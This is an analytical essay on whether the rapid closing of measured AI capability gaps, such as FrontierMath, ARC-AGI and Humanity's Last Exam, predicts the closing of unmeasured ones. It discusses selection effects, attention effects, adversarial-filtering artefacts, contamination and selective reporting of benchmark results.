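# Inferring from closed AI capability gaps to unmeasured ones, and the selection effects involved

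## What capability gaps are and what people infer from their closing

A capability gap is a task or ability at which AI systems do clearly worse than competent humans. In the past few years, several gaps that critics had treated as lasting weaknesses closed quickly. Competition mathematics is the best-documented case, and the abstract puzzles of the ARC-AGI tests are another. Many people conclude that the remaining gaps will soon close too, including those nobody has measured. That conclusion depends on the closed gaps being a fair sample of all gaps. This is doubtful because the closed gaps on record are mostly ones that somebody noticed, built a test for, publicised and trained systems on.

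AI models often have capability gaps alongside strengths, an unevenness usually called jaggedness. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, an October 2025 talk, the policy researcher Toner gives the example of models that could answer about half of a set of PhD-level science questions but struggled to tell whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice.

### Tests, and training on tests

Most evidence about gaps comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that let people compare AI systems. FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a typical one. It consists of several hundred original problems by expert mathematicians, and its hardest part, Tier 4, now has 43. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a system submits a short piece of Python code that returns its answer, and gets one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise.

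A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score near its ceiling, so its scores can't distinguish a good system from an extremely good one. Two older mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, were saturated by September 2024, and OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) no longer used them to tell frontier models apart. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), most benchmarks saturate within years of their introduction, and some within months.

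A verifiable task is one whose result a program can check automatically and with little computation, as with every FrontierMath problem. Toner's example of a task that is not verifiable is planning a child's summer: some camps last a day and some a week, the child's friends are going to particular ones, and the reviews vary. The planning isn't intellectually hard, but it would be difficult to write a program to grade the plan.

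The distinction matters because of reinforcement learning. In its simplest version, a system attempts a problem many times, a program grades each attempt, and training makes whatever led to correct answers more likely. If the grading is reliable, developers can repeat this on an enormous scale. Toner credits this method for the speed of progress in mathematics and code.

Hill-climbing means repeatedly adjusting a system to raise its score on a chosen measure. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, OpenAI trained its model o1 further on programming and added a procedure for choosing which of its many candidate solutions to submit. That procedure accounted for nearly 60 of the system's 213 points. Such work can make a system better at programming in general or only at the contest, and we can't tell which from the contest score.

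### Three meanings of "closed"

People call a gap closed when a system scores near a test's maximum, when it matches human performance, or when users can rely on it in practice. These milestones can be years apart, and much confusion comes from treating them as the same.

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a system can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that exposure to old flaws had affected the result, so it built a second set from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on that set, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The newer set may simply be harder, so the drop alone does not measure memorisation, but a reader who saw only the 100% would not have expected a score of 39.0%.

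Whether a model has matched humans depends on which humans it is compared with. In 2024 OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs to answer GPQA Diamond, a set of hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Its o1 model beat them with a score of about 77%, well below the maximum. OpenAI added that this did not make o1 "more capable than a PhD in all respects", only better at some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve.

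Dependable use is the hardest of the three to establish. Toner recounts how Anthropic let its model Claude run a small office shop in 2025. Claude stocked and sold goods, which was impressive, but it also invented a payment address, sold metal cubes at a loss and passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15. Those failures came from an older model, but more than a year later Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reported, from Epoch's own polling, that people who use AI at work mostly use it for part of a task.

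### How the mathematics gap closed

About five years ago, OpenAI's researchers were delighted when a model scored 55% on a test of grade-school word problems. Children aged nine to twelve had scored 60% on the same test, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*. By 2023, the company's best model passed it easily.

Competition problems came next. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest American high-school students, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average. OpenAI's o1, its successor in reasoning, solved 74% with one attempt per problem, and 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts.

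The International Mathematical Olympiad requires full proofs. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems earned 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score, but experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages, and the computation took two to three days. A year later a version of Google's Gemini worked directly from the official problem text, kept to the contestants' 4.5-hour limit and earned 35 points, a gold-medal score. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that the olympiad's own coordinators graded the answers but did not examine the system or process that produced them. OpenAI announced the same score, and Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, notes that both systems solved the same five problems and failed the sixth. The two systems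 had therefore matched the best young mathematicians but had not reached the maximum score.

FrontierMath Tier 4 was supposed to last longer. Its problems can take a specialist days. In July 2025, according to Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, the best model scored 6.3%, which is three problems out of 48, and most leading models scored zero. The later scores rose in steps:

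- GPT-5 Pro reached 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.
- Gemini 3 Pro reached 19% and GPT-5.2 Pro 31%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*.
- GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.
- Claude Fable 5 reached 88% in June 2026, on a corrected problem set, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.
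- GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026, also on the corrected set, according to OpenAI.

Days later, Astra solved the one problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

In June 2026 Epoch AI repaired 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed another 7, so faulty questions partly explain the low early scores. But even if all 19 had been unanswerable as written, the three correct answers in July 2025 would have been only about 10% of the sound problems. Going from about 10% to 97.6% in fourteen months is still very fast.

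Another worry is that OpenAI, which paid for FrontierMath, could see 28 of the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI could not see. Leaked answers would have produced the opposite pattern, though with so few problems the difference could be due to chance.

Mathematicians have meanwhile begun to use these systems in their work. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 4% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in April 2026 and 25% did in August, with 6% crediting AI with a substantial contribution to the research. These figures show a sharp rise in use, but they are weaker evidence that the systems are dependable, because an acknowledgement does not show how much checking the mathematician had to do.

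### The inference

The argument that people build on cases like this one has three steps:

1. Gaps that had stood for a long time closed abruptly.
2. Those gaps are typical of capability gaps in general.
3. So the remaining gaps will close soon, including those in the abilities that AI systems would need to seize control from humans.

People usually state the first and the last and leave out the middle one. The journalist Kevin Roose, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, wrote in August 2026 that almost nobody was allowing for the possibility that models "just keep plowing through every discipline the way they're plowing through math". Roose is reasonable to raise this possibility. Mint asks whether it is only a matter of time before AI moves on from mathematics to everyone else's work. Treating Roose's possibility or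 Mint's question as a forecast requires assuming that mathematics is typical of other fields.

The mathematics record supports the claim that gaps close abruptly well, at least for test scores. The argument is more vulnerable in assuming that measured gaps are typical of unmeasured ones, though this assumption has some support, since scores on seemingly unrelated benchmarks tend to rise together. Epoch AI offers two explanations. An underlying general ability may improve with each model, or companies may be working separately on every domain they care about, for instance by buying training data for each. A general ability should bring progress on tasks that nobody has tested, whereas separate efforts give no particular reason to expect it.

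Some people reach the same conclusion for a different reason. Toner describes people who expect AI's weak spots to last only until it can automate AI research and then fix them itself. She thinks they might be right. Their argument depends on AI research being among the gaps that close early, but not on mathematics being typical of other capabilities.

### Selection and treatment

A sample of closed capability gaps can mislead in two main ways, which a pothole example illustrates. Suppose residents report some of a town's potholes, and the road crew fills a reported hole in ten days on average. Someone who applied that average to every hole in town would probably expect repairs too soon, for two reasons. First, residents mostly report holes on busy streets, which the crew would have reached fairly soon anyway. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the observed cases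 differ systematically from the unobserved ones. Second, reporting a hole brings the crew sooner, which is a treatment effect. For capability gaps, the treatment effect of measurement is the change in a gap's closing time caused by people measuring and publicising it.

Made-up numbers help to separate them. Say that an unreported hole lasts 30 days on a busy street and 90 days in a back lane. The reader of the log, who expects ten days in the back lane, is wrong by 80 days. Of these, 20 come from the effect of reporting (30 − 10) and 60 from the difference between streets (90 − 30). In general, write T₁ for the time a gap takes to close if people measure it and T₀ for the time it takes if they do not. Then, taking averages,

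T₀(unmeasured gaps) − T₁(measured gaps) = [T₀(measured gaps) − T₁(measured gaps)] + [T₀(unmeasured gaps) − T₀(measured gaps)].

The left side is the forecaster's error. The first bracket is the treatment effect, with its sign reversed so that a speed-up counts as positive, and the second is the selection effect. Both brackets contain T₀ for measured gaps, which nobody can observe. Competition mathematics, for example, had many tests, so we can't observe how it would have progressed without them.

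If holes get fixed quickly mainly because people report them, a back-lane hole will also get fixed quickly once somebody reports it. Likewise, an untested ability could improve fast after someone builds a good test for it. If the speed depends mainly on which streets the holes are in, a new report will not help much.

### Why the record may mislead

Some abilities are hard to score. In May 2026 Greg Burnham of Epoch AI declared the classic reasoning benchmarks dead and told builders of new ones to give up at least one of four conveniences: text-only tasks, short tasks, easy grading, and human experts who still outperform AI. Most past benchmarks had all four. A test of an ability such as keeping a group of suppliers on good terms over several years would have none of the first three. Without a score, a gap in that ability can't be counted among those that closed, even if it does close.

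Developers also work on the tasks that benchmarks measure. Google gave its olympiad system extra reinforcement learning on mathematical reasoning, a selected collection of good solutions, and hints on approaching olympiad problems. This preparation is legitimate, but tasks without a benchmark don't get it. The extreme case is what Epoch AI calls "benchmaxxing", where a developer pursues high scores while the model lags at the abilities the scores are supposed to measure. Epoch AI still considers it an open question how far gains from reinforcement learning carry over to tasks that are hard to verify.

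Failures are also easy to overlook. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that an internal version of Astra had solved ten major open problems, it provided manuscripts for all ten. Its researcher Noam Brown mentioned that the company had tried other major problems without success, but he didn't say how many. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) avoids this by fixing its list of problems beforehand, which lets it report a success rate that a list of successes alone can't provide. It uses 68 open problems of the kind that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed, with a budget of $300 for each, and Astra solved two of them (3%). These problems are harder than Tier 4's by construction, since no human has solved them either, so the low score does not contradict the saturation of Tier 4.

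The last reason points the other way, because some unmeasured gaps may already have closed. One of Astra's ten results was the existence of non-sofic groups, a central open question in group theory. After the announcement, people found that two models already on the market, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, could prove it in an ordinary chat window. thezvi calls this a "proofs overhang", meaning that the models had the ability but nobody had asked them to use it. Anyone who had listed the question as beyond the released models would have been wrong, although the later users knew that the problem was within reach, which is a considerable hint.

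Scoring, effort and forgotten failures probably make the record of closed gaps overstate the speed of AI progress. But people who build benchmarks look for tasks that current systems fail, so the measured gaps may be harder to close than the average unmeasured one. Together with the gaps that have closed unnoticed, this could outweigh the other biases for some abilities and not for others. The direction of the total bias therefore has to be estimated and can't be found by counting the reasons on each side.

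## Recording how each gap came to be measured

To estimate the bias, a forecaster should list the gaps and record how each one came to be measured. The pothole log would need the same information. A hole that a councillor reported outside his own house and one that a surveyor found on a randomly chosen street each count as one repaired hole, but only the surveyor's is useful evidence about the rest of the town.

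A capability gap is usually recorded when it meets five conditions: someone can state the weakness, a test can score it cheaply, humans pass the test, current AI systems fail it, and the test's builders expect it to be informative soon. Four of these conditions mostly favour gaps that close fast. The requirement that current systems fail favours gaps that close slowly, though it also creates a statistical artefact that looks like fast progress.

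### The five conditions

Nobody can build a test for a weakness they can't describe, and describing one is hard. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined the ability they were testing. The reviewers considered nearly half of those definitions contested, meaning that the term, such as "harmlessness", has many possible definitions or no clear one. These shares are rough, because two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately.

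Gaps that are easy to state probably close faster, because a developer who knows exactly what a system gets wrong can collect training examples of it. Vaguer abilities, such as good judgement, tend to stay off the list or get onto it through a stand-in. If a system then saturates the stand-in, the forecaster should record the stand-in as closed and leave the ability open. Even mathematics has this problem. AIME candidates can't use calculators, so the exam uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, and Bean and colleagues point out that a high score would not predict how well a model would do with larger ones.

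Ease of scoring is the condition that most clearly favours gaps that close fast, since developers can train models on whatever a program can grade. In the same review, 81% of benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching, where an answer counts only if it matches the key, and 41% relied on it alone. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 100 critical studies and found that evaluators concentrate on text and one-off tests, although people increasingly use AI in long interactions.

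MirrorCode shows how much precise scoring can help a system. It is a programming benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. The system must rebuild an existing program from its documentation, without seeing the source code, and can compare its output with the original's without limit. Tom Adamczewski, who develops the benchmark, said on an Epoch AI podcast that he had meant it to be very hard, but models saturated many of the early tasks before he could release them. He attributes this partly to the specification being so exact that the system can measure its progress.

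Having to demonstrate that humans can do a task distorts the sample of measured gaps, even though the condition itself doesn't, since every capability gap meets it. Paying people to sit an exam is affordable, but paying them to spend a month on each of fifty projects mostly isn't. Only 32% of the benchmarks in the 445-benchmark review came with a comparison to a human baseline. Adamczewski thinks an unassisted engineer would need several weeks for the hardest MirrorCode task that AI can definitely complete, but he calls this figure extremely speculative. Gaps with a solid human comparison are therefore mostly in short tasks, which AI systems have generally mastered before long ones. The ARC-AGI puzzles, whose designers wanted them to be easy for people and hard for AI, are also short.

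Measuring only tasks that current systems fail favors gaps that close slowly. Greg Burnham's rule of thumb is that if someone spends half a day trying to get an AI system to do a useful task and it still can't, a benchmark can be made from that. This rule excludes everything that AI already does. Burnham also advises benchmark builders to test a few of their harder tasks early and to change projects if a model solves them, which would remove many of the gaps that were about to close.

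Builders also want informative results soon. A test on which every system scores zero for ten years can't rank systems or show progress, and few people would pay for it. Epoch AI describes its choices partly as bets on which capabilities will have an economic effect in the near term, and it names hacking and operating ordinary computer software as candidates. A capability that will matter soon won't necessarily improve soon, but builders who look for important capabilities will often choose ones that do, and METR suspects that people pick benchmarks where progress is already near. The wish for early results therefore favours gaps that close quickly, even in tests that sound as if they were meant to last. Humanity's Last Exam, released in January 2025, called it plausible that models would exceed 50% by the end of that year.

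### Humanity's Last Exam and the filter

Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects. The non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected them from nearly 1,000 experts, offering a prize pool of $500,000. They used adversarial filtering, keeping only questions that AI systems at the time got wrong.

Each question submitted to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) was first tested on leading models, four for questions with images and six for text-only questions. A question passed if every model got it wrong, except that one model could be right on a multiple-choice question, since it might have guessed. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Human reviewers then chose among these for quality.

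When the organisers ran models on the finished exam, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. OpenAI's o3-mini, which can't read images, scored 13.4% on the text-only questions. The organisers describe such low scores as "partially by design". But o1's score still needs explaining, because o1 was one of the models used to screen the questions, which should have kept its score close to zero.

The explanation is that a model's answers vary from one run to the next. Suppose a builder has 1,000 questions. A certain model has a 10% chance of solving each of the 500 hard ones and a 50% chance of solving each of the 500 easier ones. The builder runs the model once and keeps the questions it fails:

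- The model fails about 450 of the hard questions (500 × 0.9).
- It fails about 250 of the easier ones (500 × 0.5).
- The filtered test therefore has 700 questions, and the model's score on them so far is zero.

The builder then runs the same model again. It solves about 45 of the remaining hard questions (450 × 0.1) and 125 of the easier ones (250 × 0.5), for a total of 170 out of 700, or about 24%. The model has not improved. It missed many of the easier questions the first time through bad luck, and the filter kept the ones it missed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

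For any mixture of questions, if p is the model's chance of solving a given question, then

expected score on the rerun = average of p(1 − p) ÷ average of (1 − p),

where both averages run over the original pool. In the example this is 0.17 ÷ 0.70. The artefact shrinks as the filter gets stricter. If the builder kept only questions that the model had failed six times in a row, about 274 would remain, nearly all of them hard, and the rerun score would be about 11%. Six different screening models have a similar effect, though probably a weaker one, because models tend to make the same mistakes.

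A forecaster who compared the 24% with the original zero would see fast progress where there was none. The remedy is to rerun the old model on the finished test and measure progress from that score. Because o1's 8.0% comes from such a rerun, the artefact can't explain a later model's lead over o1. Phan and colleagues also warn that small movements near zero on their exam are not strong evidence of progress.

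However, a rerun doesn't correct for the screening model's particular weaknesses. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that tests built this way were harder for all models but seemed to lower the screening model's scores most. Since o1 had screened the questions and o3-mini had not, this could have exaggerated o3-mini's lead. But on text-only questions, o3-mini beat o1 by 18.6% to 7.4% in mathematics and by 15.3% to 6.9% in physics, while losing by 5.2% to 8.8% in the humanities. Screening would probably have lowered o1's scores in every subject, so much of the lead looks like a real advantage in mathematical subjects.

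Filtering can also make a weakness look broader than it is. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) notes that filtering may remove questions that test skills the task requires but the screening model already has. A score of 5% on the remaining questions is then weak evidence of how well the model does the whole task.

People who expect the remaining gaps to close quickly can fairly reply that if a system later saturates the filtered test, it can answer the hard questions and should do at least as well on the easy ones the builders removed. In the example above, hard questions make up 64% of the filtered test but only 50% of the original thousand. A later model that solves 80% of the hard questions and all of the easier ones would score 87% on the filtered test and 90% on the full set. The artefact inflates the first rise from zero, but the reply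 concerns the final score, so a forecaster can discount the early rise and still give the final score full credit.

But the reply covers only the pool that the questions came from. Humanity's Last Exam banned open-ended questions and told its reviewers to reject requests for proofs or explanations and anything about what is ethical. A very high score would be strong evidence about other hard questions with short, checkable answers, including easier ones that nobody has tested. It would be much weaker evidence about running a laboratory or settling a dispute, because the pool excluded open-ended tasks like these, however hard its questions were. Phan and colleagues say that high accuracy alone would not suggest an ability to do research autonomously.

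Benchmark builders can also screen questions against people. GPQA tested its questions on experts from other fields, checking for instance that physicists found the chemistry questions hard. It dates from the end of 2023, and Burnham thinks models only really saturated it two years later, although o1 had saturated some supposedly hard mathematics tests as soon as it came out. One benchmark doesn't prove that human screening makes tests last longer, but the screening does avoid mistaking a model's bad luck on a question for difficulty.

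By August 2026, models had not saturated Humanity's Last Exam as they had older exams. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists it among the newer, harder tests that leading developers now prefer to report. Its practical ceiling may be well below 100%, since the organisers estimate that experts disagree about 15.4% of the public questions. A forecaster should therefore decide in advance what score will count as closing the gap.

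### Which results developers publish

A gap that meets all five conditions can still be hard to follow, because developers choose which scores to announce. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when announcing 139 model releases in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 63% were highlighted by only one developer and 39% in only one release. They classify ten of the fifteen most popular benchmarks as testing mathematics at least in part, including the most popular, the 2025 AIME.

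So a reader who learns about AI from announcements will see a lot of mathematics and a changing mix of other things. Baack and colleagues regard the highlighted results as a curated selection from the companies' internal tests. Their data can't show how often a company leaves out a bad result, because nobody outside the company has the full list. They also excluded model cards, the technical documents that accompany a release, which may be more complete.

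The categories developers assign to tests are unreliable too. LiveCodeBench is a programming benchmark, but only 54% of the releases that highlighted it presented it as one. Others listed it under reasoning or the ability to act as an agent, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". A forecaster who copied these labels could count one saturated programming test as three separate closed gaps. It is safer to record the test's name and what its questions ask for.

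Independent testing only partly solves this problem. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) collects scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, and roughly four in five come from the developers' own materials. A forecaster can limit the influence of any one company by listing only benchmarks that at least two developers report. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) applies this rule to 267 launch posts and technical documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, and keeps 166 benchmarks. The rule removes tests that suit a single company's marketing but keeps those the whole industry is working on, so it does not correct for the effect of attention.

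A benchmark score may be missing for several reasons. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 came out without scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, or MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* attributes many of these omissions to saturation, since the best models had already scored above 90% on MMLU, but adds that a developer may also omit a test because of its cost or for strategic reasons. In such cases, the record should say "not reported" and should not classify the gap as open or closed on that evidence.

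Published scores also need a note about their origin. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites an interview in which Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. If so, no single system had all the announced abilities. OpenAI and Epoch AI did not disclose OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath until OpenAI released o3, and their agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems was only verbal. Later scores showed no sign of leaked answers, but readers of the first o3 results couldn't know that.

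Gaps in dangerous abilities are poorly documented for reasons that have little to do with how fast they close, so a forecaster can't infer from the thin record that progress on them is slow. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam refused questions related to weapons of mass destruction. When developers do test for dangerous abilities, they publish unevenly. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares developers' reports on chemical and biological tests with a recommended reporting standard and finds that some recommended details appear in none of them, possibly because developers worry about revealing something harmful.

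### A record sheet for three gaps

The sheet below covers one heavily measured gap, one with a specialised test and one that hardly anybody has measured. The second and third come from Epoch AI's account of what it would like to know about AI. The specialised test, Epoch's EBR-bench, has AI systems play a long, campaign-style board game repeatedly. The systems play reasonably well from the start, so the gap is in learning from experience rather than in playing the game.

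| | Answering expert exam questions | Learning from repeated attempts | Guiding a factory repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated weakness | Fails closed-ended questions at the limit of expert knowledge | Barely improves at a task by repeating it | Can't talk a less-skilled technician through mending a machine |
| Test | Humanity's Last Exam | EBR-bench | None in common use |
| Scoring | Automatic, against a short answer | Change in results from one play to the next | Would need a machine, a technician and a judge |
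| Human comparison | Experts wrote the questions and answers | Assumed, since people usually improve with practice | Skilled mechanics do this at work |
| Evidence that AI fails | Up to six models screened each question | Little or no improvement over repeated plays | Epoch AI's impression, without scores |
| Builders' expectation | Above 50% plausible within a year | To detect the ability if it ever appears | No builder yet, but high economic value |
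| Source of scores | Organisers at first, then largely developers | Epoch AI | None |
| Likely bias from entry | Towards fast closure, because answers are short and checkable | Unclear: games are easy to score, but nobody had seen early progress | Missing from the record mainly because testing is expensive, so probably slower than measured gaps |

The last row is a judgement, and another forecaster could fill it in differently. The repair entry belongs in the table even though most of its cells are nearly empty. A list of benchmarks would leave it out, and the average closing time would then describe only the abilities that were convenient to test.

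The row for expectations is worth filling in before any results arrive. If Adamczewski had written down every MirrorCode task when he thought of it, along with how long he expected it to stay unsolved, the tasks that models solved during development would count as gaps that closed very quickly. A forecaster who starts from the published benchmark misses these tasks, because it includes only those that were still worth publishing.

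## Separating the effect of attention from general progress

Knowing how a gap came to be recorded doesn't tell a forecaster whether recording it made it close sooner. AI systems improved at most things during the same years that developers were trying to raise benchmark scores, so general progress and attention nearly always occur together. If attention was the main reason measured gaps closed, an untested ability could stay weak for a long time while one benchmark after another saturates. If attention had little effect, forecasters don't need to correct the closing times of measured gaps for it.

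### The argument that benchmark progress is a biased guide

Developers adjust their systems to raise benchmark scores, which improves performance on the benchmark more than on similar tasks that nobody scores. These adjustments probably also help with other tasks that would be easy to score, since practice on one kind of hard exam question should help with another. It is much less clear that they help with abilities that are hard to test, such as working out which of a client's six complaints is the serious one.

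Having a score also helps in itself, because an engineer can change the training data and soon learn whether the change worked. Without a score, as when trying to improve a model's judgement, engineers have to rely on impressions and may disagree about whether the new model is any better. Unmeasured abilities should therefore improve more slowly even with equal effort, and forecasters who take their base rate from past benchmarks will tend to expect the remaining gaps to close sooner than they do.

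On the GPQA science questions, for example, GPT-4 did little better than guessing, and about 18 months later the best reasoning models beat PhD-level experts. Taken alone, those two results exaggerate how much the models improved as research assistants. GPT-4 already knew a great deal of science, and the models of early 2025 still needed close supervision on real projects.

The argument gives the direction of the bias but not its size. It also stops applying to an ability once somebody builds a test for it. Companies can afford to build tests for any testable ability that would earn them a lot of money.

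Another reply is that companies may have good reasons to neglect judgement for now. If their researchers have more promising ideas than time to program them, faster programming would help them more than better taste in research. Slow progress on taste would then reflect companies' priorities rather than the difficulty of improving it, and could speed up once they turned to it. This supports the view that the remaining gaps will close eventually more than the view that they will close soon, because outsiders don't know when companies will start working on them.

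### How attention raises a score

Contamination, the presence of test questions or close variants in the training data, can raise a score without improving the ability being tested. A gap can therefore look closed on a leaderboard when it is still open.

A developer who wants better puzzle scores can have a program or another AI model generate thousands of puzzles in the same style, then train on this synthetic data. The model may really learn to solve such puzzles, which closes the gap, but this happens because somebody paid for that targeted training. Prizes have a similar effect by bringing in outside teams. When the organisers make winners publish their code, every developer can copy the methods.

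Attention can also uncover an ability that a model already had. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the company was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores on a set of simple games, since the model had solved open problems in mathematics and beaten Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI turned on two settings, one that kept the model's earlier reasoning between moves and one that condensed long histories, and the scores tripled. In one game, no model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels with the new settings. The model itself hadn't changed. OpenAI might never have investigated the low scores if the benchmark had been obscure.

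François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, and his colleagues argue in *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop et al., 2026) that current reasoning systems can reliably automate a type of task if their training data cover the subject and the task gives checkable feedback. They think this needs no new science and is limited by society's willingness to pay for the data, the checking programs and the computation. If they are right, when a checkable gap closes depends mostly on when somebody thinks closing it is worth the money. Forecasters should then consider who is about to pay for a given ability as well as how long gaps have usually lasted.

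### The ARC-AGI series

Chollet published the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill in every enclosed area. Every puzzle has its own rule, and none requires more knowledge than small children have, such as recognising objects and counting. Two people who tried the hidden test puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

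From 2020 to early 2024, neither a public test with a contest attached nor the general progress that came from making models larger was enough to close this gap. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the winner of a 2020 contest solved 20% of the hidden puzzles, and the best score had risen to only about 34% by early 2024. Over the same period, developers scaled up their language models by a factor of more than 10,000.

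Attention rose sharply in 2024, when Chollet and Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize to promote what they called a "relatively obscure" benchmark. The best contest entry that year scored 55.5%. In December, Chollet and Knoop tested a preview of OpenAI's o3, which scored 75.7% within the cost limit of their public leaderboard and 87.5% with far more computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on most of the public practice puzzles, which are intended for that use. By January, nearly everyone in tech had heard of the benchmark, according to ARC Prize (2025).

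The prize may not explain all of this progress, because o3 was one of the first reasoning models, and these improved at mathematics and programming at the same time. The 55.5% score is better evidence for an effect of attention, because it came from people working specifically on this benchmark.

### Version 2 and the 2025 contest

The second version, released in March 2025, kept the format but made the rules harder to infer, and at least two members of the public solved each puzzle. At launch, ARC Prize (2025) reported 0% for language models without reasoning training and single-digit scores for reasoning systems. The leading score was 3.0% in May 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6%, the best result among the commercial models ARC Prize had verified when it published its review of the contest in December 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra.

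The 2025 contest shows how much a team can do by working on one benchmark. It drew 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries. A team called NVARC won with a score of 24%, at $0.20 per puzzle. Its small language model trained further on the examples in each new puzzle before answering, a method called test-time training that carried over from the previous year's contest. NVARC also relied heavily on synthetic puzzles.

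An even smaller system, the Tiny Recursive Model, won the contest's prize for the best paper. It has seven million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and scored 45% on version 1 and 8% on version 2. It solves puzzles but can't hold a conversation or write a program, yet its 8% was in the same range as the leading commercial systems' scores when version 2 came out. Work on the puzzles can therefore produce scores of that size without any general progress.

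Targeted work helped the large models too. The company Poetiq built a refinement loop around Google's Gemini 3 Pro, in which the model proposes solutions, checks them and revises them. This raised the score on version 2 from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. Refinement suits these puzzles because a proposed rule that fails to reproduce the examples must be wrong, whereas a request to calm an angry supplier comes with no such check.

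There is also direct evidence that developers' training data included ARC puzzles. ARC Prize gives language models the grids as lists of digits, with instructions that mention neither ARC nor colours. Yet while solving one puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Target is Green (3)" and called the digit 6 magenta, which are the colours ARC-AGI uses for those digits.

Chollet and colleagues infer that Gemini's training data contained a good deal of ARC material. The hidden puzzles resemble the public ones, so practice on the public ones gives a model an advantage that a private test set can't remove, even if no hidden puzzles leaked. In its review of the contest year, ARC Prize (2025) could not tell whether the material had been included by accident or on purpose, or exactly how much it had helped.

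### Version 3

For the third version, in March 2026, ARC Prize replaced the static puzzles with 135 small turn-based games. The games come without instructions, so players have to work out the controls, the goal and how to reach it. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize (2026) reported a score of 0.26% for frontier AI at launch, and a later revision gave 0.50% for the best model of that time.

Two newer models did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18%, and examines 160 replays to find out why. The models often noticed what a button did, such as rotating an object, without working out how this could help them win. They also mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris and Frogger, and wasted moves on the wrong theory. The published analysis gave developers a list of things to fix.

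Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize tests models with a standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games and controls what it can remember. On that harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, and in September 2026 Astra scored 62.7%. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own memory features.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared that 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two figures came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a large rise. The article also reports that Nvidia built a harness with which Opus 5 cleared every level. So part of the apparent gap between the models came from their harnesses.

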